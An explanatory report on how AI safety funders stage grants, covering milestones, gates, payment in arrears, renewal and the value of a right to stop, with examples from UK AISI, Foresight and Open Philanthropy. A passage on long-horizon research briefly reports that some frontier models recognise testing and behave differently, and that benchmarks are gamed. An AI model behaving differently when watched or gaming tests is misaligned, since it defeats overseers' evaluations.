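# Staged funding, milestones and renewal decisions in AI safety research

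## What staged funding is and why AI safety funders use it

Staged funding means paying for research in parts, with later payments depending on something that happens after the work begins, such as a cost report, a result, or the funder's decision to continue. Its opposite is the single award, in which the funder commits the full amount at the start and makes no later decision about whether to continue. Public research agencies and AI safety funders use both.

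*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) limits AI safety research to technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. This work includes methods for measuring a system's risk, building systems that behave as intended (alignment), monitoring systems in use and intervening when they misbehave (control), and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Many funders also pay for policy research, which this definition leaves out.

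AI safety funding comes from philanthropic foundations, governments and AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of the foundations. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026. The digest's numbers are often best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Governments pay through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AI companies do safety research in-house and also support outsiders, sometimes in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service.

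Governments, philanthropies and AI companies often pay into one fund. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists British, Canadian and Australian public bodies among its backers, alongside Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI put in $7.5 million and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, said its money would not influence the choice of projects.

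### Five forms of award on one project

A project at the top of that range might cost £1 million over three years. Suppose three researchers want to develop a method for detecting when an AI system hides its abilities. They expect to spend £300,000 in the first year and £350,000 in each of the next two, mostly on salaries and computing. By the end of the first year, they plan to have a prototype that works on small models they have trained to hide an ability. Ultimately, they and the funder want to know whether the method would work on a system that a company builds five years from now.

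Under a single award, the funder promises the whole £1 million on day one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) calls its version a standard grant. NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants* defines this as a grant in which NSF agrees to a level of support for a fixed period and states no intention of giving more without a new proposal. If the funder also transfers all the money at once, the team or the university that employs it holds the money, and only the team can stop the work unless there is fraud or a breach of the agreement. After twelve months, the team knows how the year went, but the funder knows only what was in the proposal and what the team has published or chosen to tell it.

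When a funder pays in arrears, the team spends first and claims its costs back after it has done the work and reported it. AISI pays its Challenge Fund grantees this way each month, according to AI Security Institute's *Grants*. In the imagined project, the host has to cover about £25,000 in unreimbursed costs at any time, which would be easy for a university but might be too much for a new charity without reserves. The funder can refuse a claim that breaks the terms, but it owes the money for agreed work that the team has done and reported, and it has no general right to stop because the idea has begun to look weak. By month twelve, the funder knows a good deal about what the team has bought and done, but may know nothing about whether the method will work.

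When a funder releases tranches on milestones, payment depends on results instead of cost reports. A tranche is one part of the award, paid separately from the rest. A milestone is a result or deliverable agreed in advance, against which the funder judges progress or pays money. Here the funder pays £300,000 at the start, £350,000 when the prototype catches, say, eight of ten test models, and the last £350,000 when the team meets a second milestone a year later. (The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme may use a looser version of this for longer or larger projects.) The funder holds the later tranches but must pay them if the team meets the agreed milestones, even if it has lost faith in the approach. Both sides know how many models the prototype caught, but the team also knows whether they were easy to catch, which the funder may not.

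A gate is a planned point at which the funder decides whether to continue, change or stop a project. A go/no-go decision is a gate written into the award, with stated criteria and a right for the funder to end the project. After year one, the funder still holds £700,000 and can stop the work. The criteria may cover more than the prototype, such as whether another group has solved the problem or whether newer AI systems have made the approach pointless. The team knows the date and the criteria in advance but not the outcome, and it usually knows better than the funder why something went wrong.

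NSF's continuing grant is similar. NSF funds an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to fund more if money is available and the results warrant it. The availability of money doesn't depend on the project, so a continuing grant can end without anyone having judged the science.

Last comes a one-year grant of £300,000 followed by renewal, which is a new award to an existing grantee, decided when the earlier one ends or is about to end. The funder promises nothing beyond the first year and may spend the other £700,000 on somebody else. Nobody has to stop the work, because it stops by default unless the team applies again and wins. Under NSF's *Chapter V*, its rules for renewal proposals, the application competes with all other proposals, and unless the programme sets its own deadline the applicant must submit it at least six months before needing the money. On a one-year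 grant that means arguing for renewal at month six, with the prototype half built. NSF also allows a shorter format, with a four-page plan and up to six publications from the previous period, but a team in its first year will seldom have the publications. (These rules may change: NSF (2026) plans to replace its current guide to proposals and awards in early 2027.)

Renewal lets the funder compare the project with its rivals, which a go/no-go decision on a single project does not require. But the team may not know whether there will be a competition to enter. In February 2026, for example, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. The AI Security Institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

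On the last day of month twelve, with £300,000 spent, the accounts of the imagined project look like this:

| Form of award | Funder has paid | Left in the award | What brings further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single award | £1,000,000 | £0 | Nothing; the team already has it |
| Monthly payment in arrears | £275,000 | £725,000 | Reports of work done and costs incurred |
| Tranches on milestones | £300,000 | £700,000 | The prototype's score, then a second milestone |
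| Go/no-go after year one | £300,000 | £700,000 | The funder's decision, on stated criteria |
| One-year grant, then renewal | £300,000 | £0 | A new application |

Real awards mix these forms, and a funder that stops paying does not always stop the work. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI names five principal supporters. If one withdrew, the others could decide to keep funding the project, so the question "who can stop it?" may have no single answer.

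### Control of spending, incentives and information

Funders attach conditions to money for several reasons, and they often use a single progress report for all of them. Requiring reports does not show that a funder is learning whether the research works, because funders often use them for other purposes.

Control of spending means making sure that the money goes where the agreement says. Public bodies have a duty to do this. The UK government's *6: Grant Agreements*, a standard for its own departments, requires every grant agreement to set out a payment schedule, performance monitoring and financial assurance, partly to reduce the risk of accidental or deliberate misuse. Monthly payment in arrears controls spending well because, if somebody checks the claims, the funder can lose at most about a month's money to a dishonest one.

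Incentives concern what researchers do with their time once they have the grant. In contract economics, the party that pays, here the funder, is called the principal, and the party that does the work, here the research team, is called the agent. Moral hazard is the problem that the principal cannot see, and so cannot directly pay for, what the agent does. A grants officer can check an invoice for computing, but not whether a researcher spent March on the hard part of the problem or on an easier related question that was more likely to yield a paper. If the prototype then fails, the final report may look the same whether the researcher worked diligently on a bad idea or got distracted from a good one. This can happen without dishonesty, because the researcher may sincerely think the easier question is better, and may be right.

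A funder that cannot see the work can still make payment depend on its result. NSF's fixed amount award does roughly this. According to a comment in NSF's *Spreadsheet for PAPPG Comments 2021*, NSF provides a set level of support without regard to actual costs, and accountability rests mainly on performance and results. The funder gives up much of its control over spending in order to link money to results. This works only as well as the result is defined. For example, a team that earns £350,000 for catching eight models out of ten has a reason to choose ten models that are easy to catch.

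When the purpose is information, the funder learns something that could change what it does next. The funder can check for this before the report arrives by listing its possible next steps and asking whether anything the report could plausibly contain would change which one it chooses.

In the ninth month of the imagined project paid in arrears, the team reports that it employed three people, spent £25,000 and ran the forty experiments it had planned, and the funder pays. If all forty experiments had come out the other way, the team would have sent much the same report and the funder would have paid the same £25,000. The report helps the funder control spending, but it contains nothing that would help the funder decide whether to continue, even if the agreement had allowed it to make that decision.

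It also works the other way round, because a funder can get information without attaching any payment to it. Under a single award it can still telephone the team after a year, or pay an outside expert to look at the prototype. It cannot use what it hears to stop this project, though it can use it when choosing the next one. (What the right to stop adds is a separate matter, and depends on how good the information is.)

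The purposes can also conflict. A researcher will probably tell a colleague that the central idea looks weak well before telling the person deciding on the remaining £700,000. AISI offers Alignment Project grantees an expert from its alignment team to discuss ideas with throughout the project. The expert may learn far more than any report contains, as long as the grantees don't start to see the conversations as inspections.

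### A five-year question and a one-year gate

A funder making a go/no-go decision after one year has to judge a project whose question may take five years to answer, even if the criteria are sensible and the team is honest. Research whose value can be judged only years after it begins is called long-horizon research, and it includes a good deal of AI safety research.

One reason is that the systems that matter most do not exist yet. The AI Security Institute funds alignment research because it considers today's methods for training and controlling AI likely to be insufficient for future systems. OpenAI said it supports outside researchers partly because it wants some work that would matter even if today's dominant methods do not scale. A first-year test on today's models checks such work on systems it was not mainly meant for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,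 2026) describes a similar problem for policymakers, an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

The tests used to measure progress are also unreliable. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore document, describe benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that developers introduce, game and saturate one after another, so a milestone defined by a benchmark score may be trivial to meet by the time it is due. They also report that some frontier models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations of one Anthropic model could not give reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. This is a problem for a project on detecting hidden abilities, because a model that hides its abilities can also invalidate the test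 of whether the project has succeeded.

Month twelve is still a useful time to review a project. By then the funder can find out whether the team managed to hire anyone, whether the experiments are feasible, and whether somebody else has already done the work. Failure may also be more informative than success. If the method cannot catch small models that the team itself trained to hide things, there is less reason to expect it to catch a stronger system that learned to do so unprompted, although some methods may only start to work on more capable models. If it does catch the small models, the five-year question is still open. The review helps the funder choose what to renew only if projects that will eventually succeed look different at month twelve from projects that will not. If both kinds have a working prototype and a confident plan for year two, the funder will renew both and end up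 in roughly the same position as if it had made a single award.

The gate can also wrongly stop a project that starts slowly but would have succeeded. A funder loses a lot by this mistake if returns are as uneven as some funders believe. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of a fund for early-stage projects, predicts that most of the fund's grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional large success will make up for the rest.

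Some of a gate's drawbacks appear before anyone reaches it. The host of the imagined project has to hire its three researchers in month one, but with a go/no-go decision at month twelve, the funder has guaranteed each of them one year's salary instead of three. FAR.AI says that having diverse funders helps it offer competitive, long-term positions, but a team with only one funder cannot spread the risk this way.

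## Payment schedules and review points in AI safety grants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a standard contract for Alignment Project grants online. The contract provides for payment in arrears and a monthly review. It also gives the government a general right to stop funding a project if it loses faith in it halfway through, which payment in arrears alone would not do. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit with a much smaller grant programme, usually pays the whole grant at the start and asks for reports afterwards.

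### The Alignment Project's contract

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project to applicants in July 2025. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI says it pays monthly in arrears once the team has reported on its milestones, though it may pay in advance in exceptional cases. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommends projects of four to six months and considers longer ones case by case. It would not pay for long-term equipment because it expected projects to be this short, or for training because it expected teams to have the skills already.

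The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the AI Security Institute (AISI) and sets the binding terms for its own awards in a standard agreement. According to AISI's *How to apply*, grantees cannot negotiate this agreement, but other funders in the coalition may use different ones. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers' projects received funding through a programme of the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, so their terms may differ from DSIT's.

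Under the agreement's monthly payment schedule, money can arrive well after a team has spent it. Suppose the three-person team imagined earlier, which spends £25,000 a month in its first year, starts work in January. It has until the tenth working day of February to claim January's costs. DSIT must then satisfy itself that the team has done the work and paid for it, and has 30 days from approving the claim to send the money. Even if an official approves the claim on the day it arrives, the team may not receive January's money until mid-March, after spending about £62,500.

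DSIT pays only for eligible costs that the team has incurred, so reaching a milestone, even early, earns no extra money. Missing a deliverable might still delay a payment. A team that solves its problem in month three of a six-month grant may lose the rest of the money if it has nothing left to spend it on. When asked whether long projects could be paid by milestone, the AI Security Institute repeated that it pays monthly in arrears.

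The monthly review gives DSIT much more discretion. DSIT compares the team's work with performance measures that both sides agreed at the start, and hears anything the team wants to say. It can then let the project continue, raise or lower the grant, change the performance measures, require the team to fix a problem, take back unspent money, or end the agreement. Changing the measures could be useful when a benchmark becomes easy partway through the grant. DSIT can also change the funded work itself with reasonable written notice, but the team needs DSIT's agreement to change it, even if its first results show that the original plan was poor.

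If DSIT thinks the team has not made satisfactory progress, it can suspend payments, reduce the grant, terminate the agreement, or demand back all or part of the money. If it considers the problem fixable, it must tell the team what is wrong and give them a reasonable chance to fix it. The published copy still contains a drafter's query about whether this list of defaults needs changing, so the final wording may differ. Either DSIT or the team can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice.

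In its answers to applicants' questions, the AI Security Institute said that a team unable to finish would go through a formal review, after which the funders might stop the money or ask for a partial refund unless there were valid reasons. The binding contract is stricter and allows DSIT to ask for all the money back.

How harsh this is depends on the performance measures, which the standard agreement leaves blank. If the imagined team promises to run forty experiments and report the results, it can meet its measures even if the detection method is useless. If it promises a method that catches eight test models out of ten, a year of careful work on an idea that proves wrong may count as unsatisfactory progress. The wording would let officials try to recover money from researchers over an honest negative result, although it would be surprising if they did.

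The notice period of thirty working days, or about six weeks, also matters to the people the team employs. A researcher on a two-year project under this agreement has only about six weeks of guaranteed funding at any time, unless the host organisation promises more out of its own money. DSIT does not pay the costs of ending anyone's employment either. Ending the agreement looks very cheap for DSIT, because if it lost faith in the imagined project, it would spend only about another £35,000 on it before the agreement ended.

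Applicants shortlisted by the AI Security Institute (AISI) each spend about three or four weeks improving their proposal with a Research Sponsor, an AISI expert who comments on the method, budget and risks. AISI excludes the sponsor from the final assessment to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias". After the award, however, the sponsor may hold meetings to review progress and discuss findings. The standard agreement names an AISI research lead as grant manager and does not require an independent panel for the monthly review. The person who knows most about the project's progress may therefore have helped to design it. That person could notice early that the project is failing, but might be reluctant to say so.

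### Longer awards and a second round that did not open

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 for the second stage and funded 60, which is fewer than one in thirteen of all applications and about six in ten of those shortlisted.

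In February 2026 AISI described the £27 million as the total support available for alignment research, made up of the original £15 million and £12 million in new money. But in a later description of the programme, it gave over £27 million as the amount awarded in the first round. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

An average that high is surprising for projects of four to six months. At the imagined team's costs, £450,000 would pay for about nine people for half a year, a large group for a typical research grant. Some projects may have spent heavily on computing, but a good number probably ran for longer than AISI recommended.

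At least one grant was for longer than AISI recommended. The ELLIS Institute, an AI research institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced a DSIT grant that would support five researchers full time for two years, four times the longest period in the recommendation. They will study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, and try to develop ways of measuring and reducing this awareness. One award is little evidence about the other 59, but it shows that AISI was willing to be flexible. The monthly reviews may also matter more than the original design implied. Over two years the funder has 24 of them, which leaves time to discover a problem, agree a remedy and see whether it works, and stopping a failing project early could save a lot of money. A four-month project hardly allows time for this.

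Teams on the shorter grants had to think about their next funding almost immediately, and they could not count on the second round that the UK government had promised for summer 2026. By mid-August, the AI Security Institute was saying that a similar programme was unlikely that year and that it expected to run other academic grant programmes instead. It gave no reason for the change.

A team that began a six-month project in March 2026 would finish in September, and might have planned to apply to the second round with its results. It can still seek funding elsewhere or ask AISI for more by submitting a rationale, a budget and an assessment of the likely impact, though AISI does not guarantee additional funding. DSIT's agreement lets research grantees spend part of the grant on developing proposals for future research grants, which is sensible when the current grant lasts six months.

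The change of plan also affects how AISI can use the results of the grants. Every team has to submit a final report, and AISI checks whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. With a second round in the summer, AISI could have used the early results to decide which teams deserved a longer grant, or which kinds of project to stop funding. It can still use the results in its new academic programmes, but the 60 teams do not know whether those programmes will suit them.

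### The Challenge Fund and the Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI had already changed the payment terms of an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, which it launched in March 2025 to give grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for AI safety and security research. At first it planned to pay teams when they completed their projects. About three months after the launch, AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced a switch to monthly payment in arrears, following feedback from potential applicants. AISI said the change would ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations, and let a wider range of teams take part.

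Under the old terms, a team with the largest grant would have had to find up to £200,000 of its own money and then wait for the government to accept the finished work. Such terms protect the funder from paying for unfinished projects, but they exclude anyone who cannot borrow or draw on reserves. By paying monthly, AISI takes on some of the risk that several months of work will produce nothing useful.

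The switch also means that the AI Security Institute (AISI) sees reports while the work is going on. AISI says Challenge Fund teams must report against financial and non-financial measures and attend regular progress meetings. It might learn a lot from these meetings, but it gave cash flow as the reason for the change, and a team could have reported every month under the old terms too.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants had a more ambitious plan for using early results. AISI ran this programme, its first, with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. It covered the harm AI could do to society and infrastructure, such as hospitals or financial markets, rather than the safety of the AI models themselves. AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, which dates from before the institute changed its name, describes a first phase of exploratory projects costing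 up to £200,000 each and a second phase of larger grants. AISI expected the Phase 1 results to help it decide what to fund in Phase 2, and one of the main measures of Phase 1's success was whether it identified promising directions for the larger grants.

This differs from a go/no-go decision on a single project because the funder is choosing among directions. A Phase 1 team might show that a weakness in hospital systems deserves much more attention, and AISI might then give the larger grant to a different team better placed to work on it. A failed project could also be useful by showing AISI where not to spend the larger grants. But researchers may be less frank about their best ideas or their failures if they expect to compete with other teams for Phase 2.

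It is unclear whether Phase 2 took place. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grants page describes 20 selected projects as being in their delivery period and does not mention a second phase, but its text seems to date from about June 2025. AISI may have started Phase 2 since then, or it may have applied what it learned to other programmes. In July 2025 it was encouraging unsuccessful Phase 1 applicants to try the Alignment Project instead. But when AISI opened Phase 1, it told applicants only that information about Phase 2 funding would come later, so a team could not reasonably have hired anyone in the expectation of receiving it.

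### Foresight's tranches

The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000. It normally pays each grant as a lump sum but may pay for larger, multi-year projects in tranches. The team then receives each later tranche only after completing the previous milestones and reporting on them.

All Foresight grantees must report twice a year on their progress against the milestones they agreed at the start. If a team is paid in tranches, Foresight can use the report to decide whether to make the next payment. A team paid in a lump sum already has the money, so its reports can't affect the current grant. Foresight can still learn from them when judging other applications, and a team that hopes for another grant has a reason to do well.

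Foresight describes the condition in slightly different ways. The guidelines require successful completion of milestones in one place, and in another they add that the team must have used its money wisely. On its programme page, Foresight says only that later payments may depend on progress. These wordings could lead to different decisions. For example, a team might miss its milestone because the first experiment showed that the original approach could not work, but now have a better one. A sympathetic reader might well say that this team has spent the money wisely and made progress. The guidelines do not cover this case, so the outcome presumably depends on a conversation between the team and Foresight.

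Foresight also wants speculative projects that could have a very large effect, and it prefers projects with concrete milestones within one to three years. An applicant can satisfy both by attaching easy milestones to a difficult idea. Foresight then gets evidence that the team is working, but little evidence about whether the difficult part will succeed.

Late in 2025 Foresight said it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in that year's third-quarter round. A team that had planned to follow a small first grant with a larger one would have been competing for far fewer grants.

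### One-year grants in 2015 and longer awards in 2025

An early AI safety programme split its grants by year, mostly for reasons unrelated to the research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, requested proposals on making AI robust and beneficial, and funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000. The institute asked for three-year budgets, but Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) explains that the institute issued the multi-year awards as consecutive one-year grants because of how its own funding worked.

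Grantees found this inconvenient. Open Philanthropy concluded from their feedback, and from the experience of a staff member who had helped run the programme, that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan work, hire people and get a university's approval for both. It called this a minor lesson that did not noticeably change its view of the programme. Nobody had split the awards to review the science, but grantees still had some of the disadvantages of annual renewal.

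Open Philanthropy read the first-year reports of eight projects that would probably not have been funded without its contribution. Six seemed to have gone fairly well, while two had made less progress than expected. This is weak evidence that a reader can tell stronger projects from weaker ones after one year. It would be much stronger if someone had checked years later whether the six turned out better than the two. Open Philanthropy was cautious about judging the programme's projects because it had not evaluated them in depth. Its update does not connect the first-year reports with any decision to stop a project.

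It also became more worried that some researchers would present work as relevant to AI safety while carrying on with what they would have done anyway. A progress report might easily miss this, because such a project can meet every milestone, publish good papers and account for all its spending. To notice the problem, the reader has to ask whether the work bears on an open question in AI safety, which comparing it with the team's own plan will not show.

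Ten years after the Future of Life Institute's call, Open Philanthropy ran a much larger one. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, for projects lasting six months to two years. Applicants began with a 300-word outline, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

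Almost all the checking that the call describes happens before the award. Larger grants get more discussion of the funder's main concerns, and every grant has to pass legal due diligence before payment. The application terms do not include a schedule of later payments or a date for deciding whether to continue funding. Individual agreements may add these, particularly for the largest grants. Milestones would make little sense for some of the money, because Open Philanthropy offered general support to existing research organisations and start-up money for new academic laboratories, and neither kind of grant needs to produce a specific result by a set date.

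### Which schemes have a gate

On paper, the DSIT agreement for the Alignment Project has a monthly gate. It is the strongest gate among these schemes, and much stronger than a funder needs just to check invoices.

Whether the monthly review works as a gate depends on how DSIT and AISI staff use it. If DSIT funds even half of the 60 projects, someone has to complete thirty reviews a month. Reviewers would naturally confirm that the team has sent its report, look for anything alarming and approve the claim. Most months they would have little else to do, because research seldom changes enough in four weeks to alter a reviewer's opinion of it. Such a review can identify a team that has failed to hire anyone or has spent the money on something else. It is unlikely to reveal that the central idea is weak, unless the Research Sponsor has followed the work closely and is willing to say so. The agreement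 would let DSIT treat most months as routine and choose one or two dates for a thorough scientific assessment, perhaps by someone who had not helped to write the proposal.

DSIT can leave on 30 working days' notice, but this right is not a gate, because it does not require anyone to consider the project on a particular day. A funder with a complete legal right to stop may never use it because nobody has the job of asking whether it should.

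Foresight's large grants have a gate at each tranche, as long as Foresight judges the work when a payment comes due and doesn't just tick off the milestone. Its lump-sum grants have none. The Systemic AI Safety Grants had a planned gate between phases that applied to the whole programme, though it may never have operated. In the Challenge Fund, the published payment terms amount to an accounting check, and the progress meetings become a gate only if the grant agreement lets AISI act on what it hears. The Future of Life Institute's yearly grants created dates at which a decision was possible, but the institute had set those dates for financial reasons. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call describes single awards with no gate after payment. (ARIA, a British research agency that also belongs to the Alignment Project coalition, wrote explicit go/no-go points into its own Safeguarded AI programme.)

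The table sets out the terms side by side. A dash marks a point that the documents discussed above do not cover.

| Scheme | Length | Payment timing | Review point | Stopping right | Route to further money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (DSIT awards) | 4 to 6 months recommended; at least one award of 2 years | Monthly in arrears | Monthly, against agreed measures | For poor progress, or on 30 working days' notice without a reason | Request for extra funding; similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
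| Challenge Fund | — | Monthly in arrears; originally on completion | Progress reports and meetings | — | Extra support case by case |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, Phase 1 | — | Under UKRI's standard terms | Regular meetings; results meant to guide Phase 2 | — | Planned Phase 2; unclear whether it took place |
| Foresight, usual grant | Short or multi-year | Lump sum | Reports twice a year | None stated | Quarterly application rounds |
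| Foresight, large multi-year grant | Several years | Tranches | Milestones, with reports twice a year | Withholding the next tranche | Next tranche, then quarterly rounds |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Often 3 years, as one-year grants | A new grant each year | First-year report | Each grant covered only one year | Next grant in the series |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Typically 6 months to 2 years for a single project | After legal due diligence | None in the application terms | None in the application terms | — |

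## What the right to stop is worth

The UK government can end an Alignment Project grant on about six weeks' notice, and the Foresight Institute can withhold the next tranche of a large grant. Economists treat a right like this as an option. The funder pays for the first stage of a project, then reviews the results before deciding whether to pay for the second. If the review costs nothing, the option can't hurt a funder that uses it sensibly, because the funder can always ignore the review and continue. How much the option helps depends on how informative the review is.

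### A project worth funding only in stages

Take a smaller project than the one on hidden abilities. Its first stage lasts a year and costs C1 = £100,000, and its second lasts two years and costs C2 = £200,000. The funder thinks the project has a p = 20% chance of succeeding if it runs to the end. It values success at V = £1.2 million, the most it would pay for the finished method if someone were selling it. A project that fails or stops early is worth nothing.

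With a single award, the funder spends £300,000 on a one-in-five chance of £1.2 million. In thousands of pounds, the expected value is pV − C1 − C2 = 240 − 300 = −60, so the funder should turn the project down.

Now add a gate at the end of the first year. Call s the share of projects that would succeed which pass it, and f the share of projects that would fail which also pass. If s and f are equal, passing means nothing. The funder always pays C1. It pays C2 only when a project passes, which has probability ps + (1 − p)f, and it receives V only when a project passes and goes on to succeed, which has probability ps. If the funder stops every project that fails the gate, the project is worth

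psV − C2(ps + (1 − p)f) − C1.

Suppose s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, and the funder backs a hundred such projects. Twenty would succeed and eighty would fail, though nobody knows in advance which. Sixteen of the twenty pass the gate, and so do twenty-four of the eighty. The funder pays £10 million for a hundred first stages and £8 million for forty second stages, and gets sixteen successes worth £19.2 million in total. The net gain is £1.2 million, or £12,000 a project. A perfect gate, with s = 1 and f = 0, would raise the gain to £100,000 a project.

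All of the gain from the gate comes from second stages that the funder did not pay for. The gate did not make any project more likely to succeed, and it led the funder to stop four projects that would have succeeded. Compared with single awards, the funder saved £200,000 on each of fifty-six failures and lost £1 million (the £1.2 million less the unspent £200,000) on each of the four successes. The net gain averages £72,000 a project, which turns an average loss of £60,000 into an average gain of £12,000.

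*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) presents a general theory of such projects and includes the example of an oil field that would lose money on average if a company drilled it without testing first. A cheap seismic test can still be worth buying, because the company can then drill only if the result is encouraging. The test is an extra expense that only informs the decision, whereas a research team would usually have to do much of its first-year work anyway.

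### When the funder would carry on anyway

By the end of the first year, the £100,000 is spent whatever the funder decides next. The second stage is worth funding if the project's chance of success, given everything the funder now knows, is above C2/V, which here is about 17%. The funder started at 20%, so if it learns nothing in the first year, it should pay for the second, even though it should not have paid for the first.

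A gate with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3 can change this decision. Sixty of the hundred projects fail it, and four of those sixty would have succeeded. When a project fails the gate, its chance of success falls to under 7%, so the funder stops.

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, forty-eight projects fail the gate, and eight of those would have succeeded. That is exactly one in six, so the funder has no reason to stop, and the project is worth −60, the same as under a single award. Passing the gate does raise a project's chance of success from 20% to 23%, but the funder would have paid for the second stage at 20% anyway. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) make the same point about start-ups in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, where they argue that investors waste the money they spend on a test if the project would still be worth financing after a bad result.

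A bad gate can also do harm if the agreement requires the funder to follow its result. Suppose half of each kind of project passes, as if the reviewer had tossed a coin. A funder that stops every project that fails ends up with −80, which is worse than if it had skipped the review.

If the funder keeps s at 0.8, the project breaks even at f = 0.375. For any f between 0.375 and 0.75, the reviews contain enough useful information to make the gate better than a single award, but not enough to make the project worth funding.

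The funder's initial opinion of the project also matters. A single award breaks even when p is 25%, and a gate with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3 lowers this to about 19%, which helps unusual ideas that most reviewers doubt. Above about 41%, however, the same gate is useless, because even a project that fails it still has a better than one-in-six chance of success. For projects it rates that highly, the funder may as well make a single award unless it can find a more accurate test.

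Some funders of AI safety research expect a few enormous successes to justify the rest of their grants. If success in the example were worth more than £3 million, with everything else unchanged, the funder should continue even after a failed gate, because a 7% chance of success would be enough to justify another £200,000. Gates can still be useful for ambitious projects. Suppose success is worth £12 million but has only a 2% chance. A single award is still worth −£60,000, while a gate raises the value to £30,000, a larger increase than for the original project. Before writing a gate into an award, a funder of ambitious work needs to decide whether it would actually stop after the worst review it can plausibly imagine.

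### A gate that comes before the evidence

The pass rates of good and bad projects depend on when the funder reviews them. On the first day there are no results to judge, so both pass at the same rate. The rates move apart as results come in, which for long-horizon research may take longer than the grant lasts.

A simple case shows how much the delay costs. The team spends its £300,000 evenly over three years, and every project that would succeed passes the gate, so s = 1. Projects that would fail become recognisable at times spread evenly over the first two, three or five years, so a gate at month twelve catches a half, a third or a fifth of them. The table gives the project's value, in thousands of pounds, for gates at different dates.

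| Date of the gate | Failures show within 2 years | Failures show within 3 years | Failures show within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | −10 | −27 | −40 |
| Month 12 | +20 | −7 | −28 |
| Month 18 | +30 | 0 | −24 |
| Month 24 | +20 | −7 | −28 |

As the gate moves towards the start, f rises towards s and the value falls back towards −60, the value of a single award. Moving the gate later helps only up to a point, because the funder knows more by then but has less money left to save. If failures take five years to show, the right to stop still saves some money, but not enough to make the project worth starting, whatever the date of the gate.

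Roberts and Weitzman assume a much kinder timetable. The funder in their model can review the project continuously, and receives the benefit only if the project reaches the end. Let C be the expected cost of finishing from here, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. They assume that σ shrinks in proportion to C, so that when half the cost remains, half the uncertainty remains too. The funder should then continue as long as

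C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all values of Y above μ. For a project with an expected benefit of exactly zero, this average is about 0.8σ. The funder should therefore pay for a project that it expects to be worth nothing, provided that finishing it costs less than 0.8σ, because it will finish only if the prospects improve along the way.

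Roberts and Weitzman's result relies heavily on uncertainty shrinking as the project spends its money. They say little is known about how this happens in most research, and they chose the assumption partly because it gives a neat answer. The project on hidden abilities falls far short of this assumption, because its budget runs out after three years and the main question may stay open for five.

The team can sometimes produce the evidence earlier. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe the most successful investors and entrepreneurs as those who identify the biggest uncertainties and find tests that resolve most of them quickly. For a research team, this would mean starting with the part most likely to fail, even if another order would be more convenient. The team working on hidden abilities might begin with the test model it thinks will be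 hardest to catch. It would then have less to show at month twelve, but the funder would learn much more from a failure on that model than from success on easy ones.

### Reviews cost money, and some good projects stop

The project is worth only £12,000 with a gate, so the review has to be cheap. The team spends a bit over £8,000 a month in its first year, so spending six weeks preparing a report and answering questions would use up the gain before the funder paid any outside experts. Twelve monthly reviews would have to cost less than £1,000 each, counting everyone's time. Larger projects can justify more expensive reviews, because stopping one can save more money and a thorough review doesn't cost ten times as much for a grant ten times the size.

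Staging can also make the research itself more expensive or worse. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models venture capital. In the model, raising more of the money at the start lowers the project's cost but gives up some of the value of waiting. For a research grant, the effect on hiring, which troubled the Future of Life Institute's grantees, may matter more. If three years of guaranteed funding attracted a better researcher and raised the chance of success from 20% to 26%, a single award without a right to stop would be worth +12, the same as the award with a gate.

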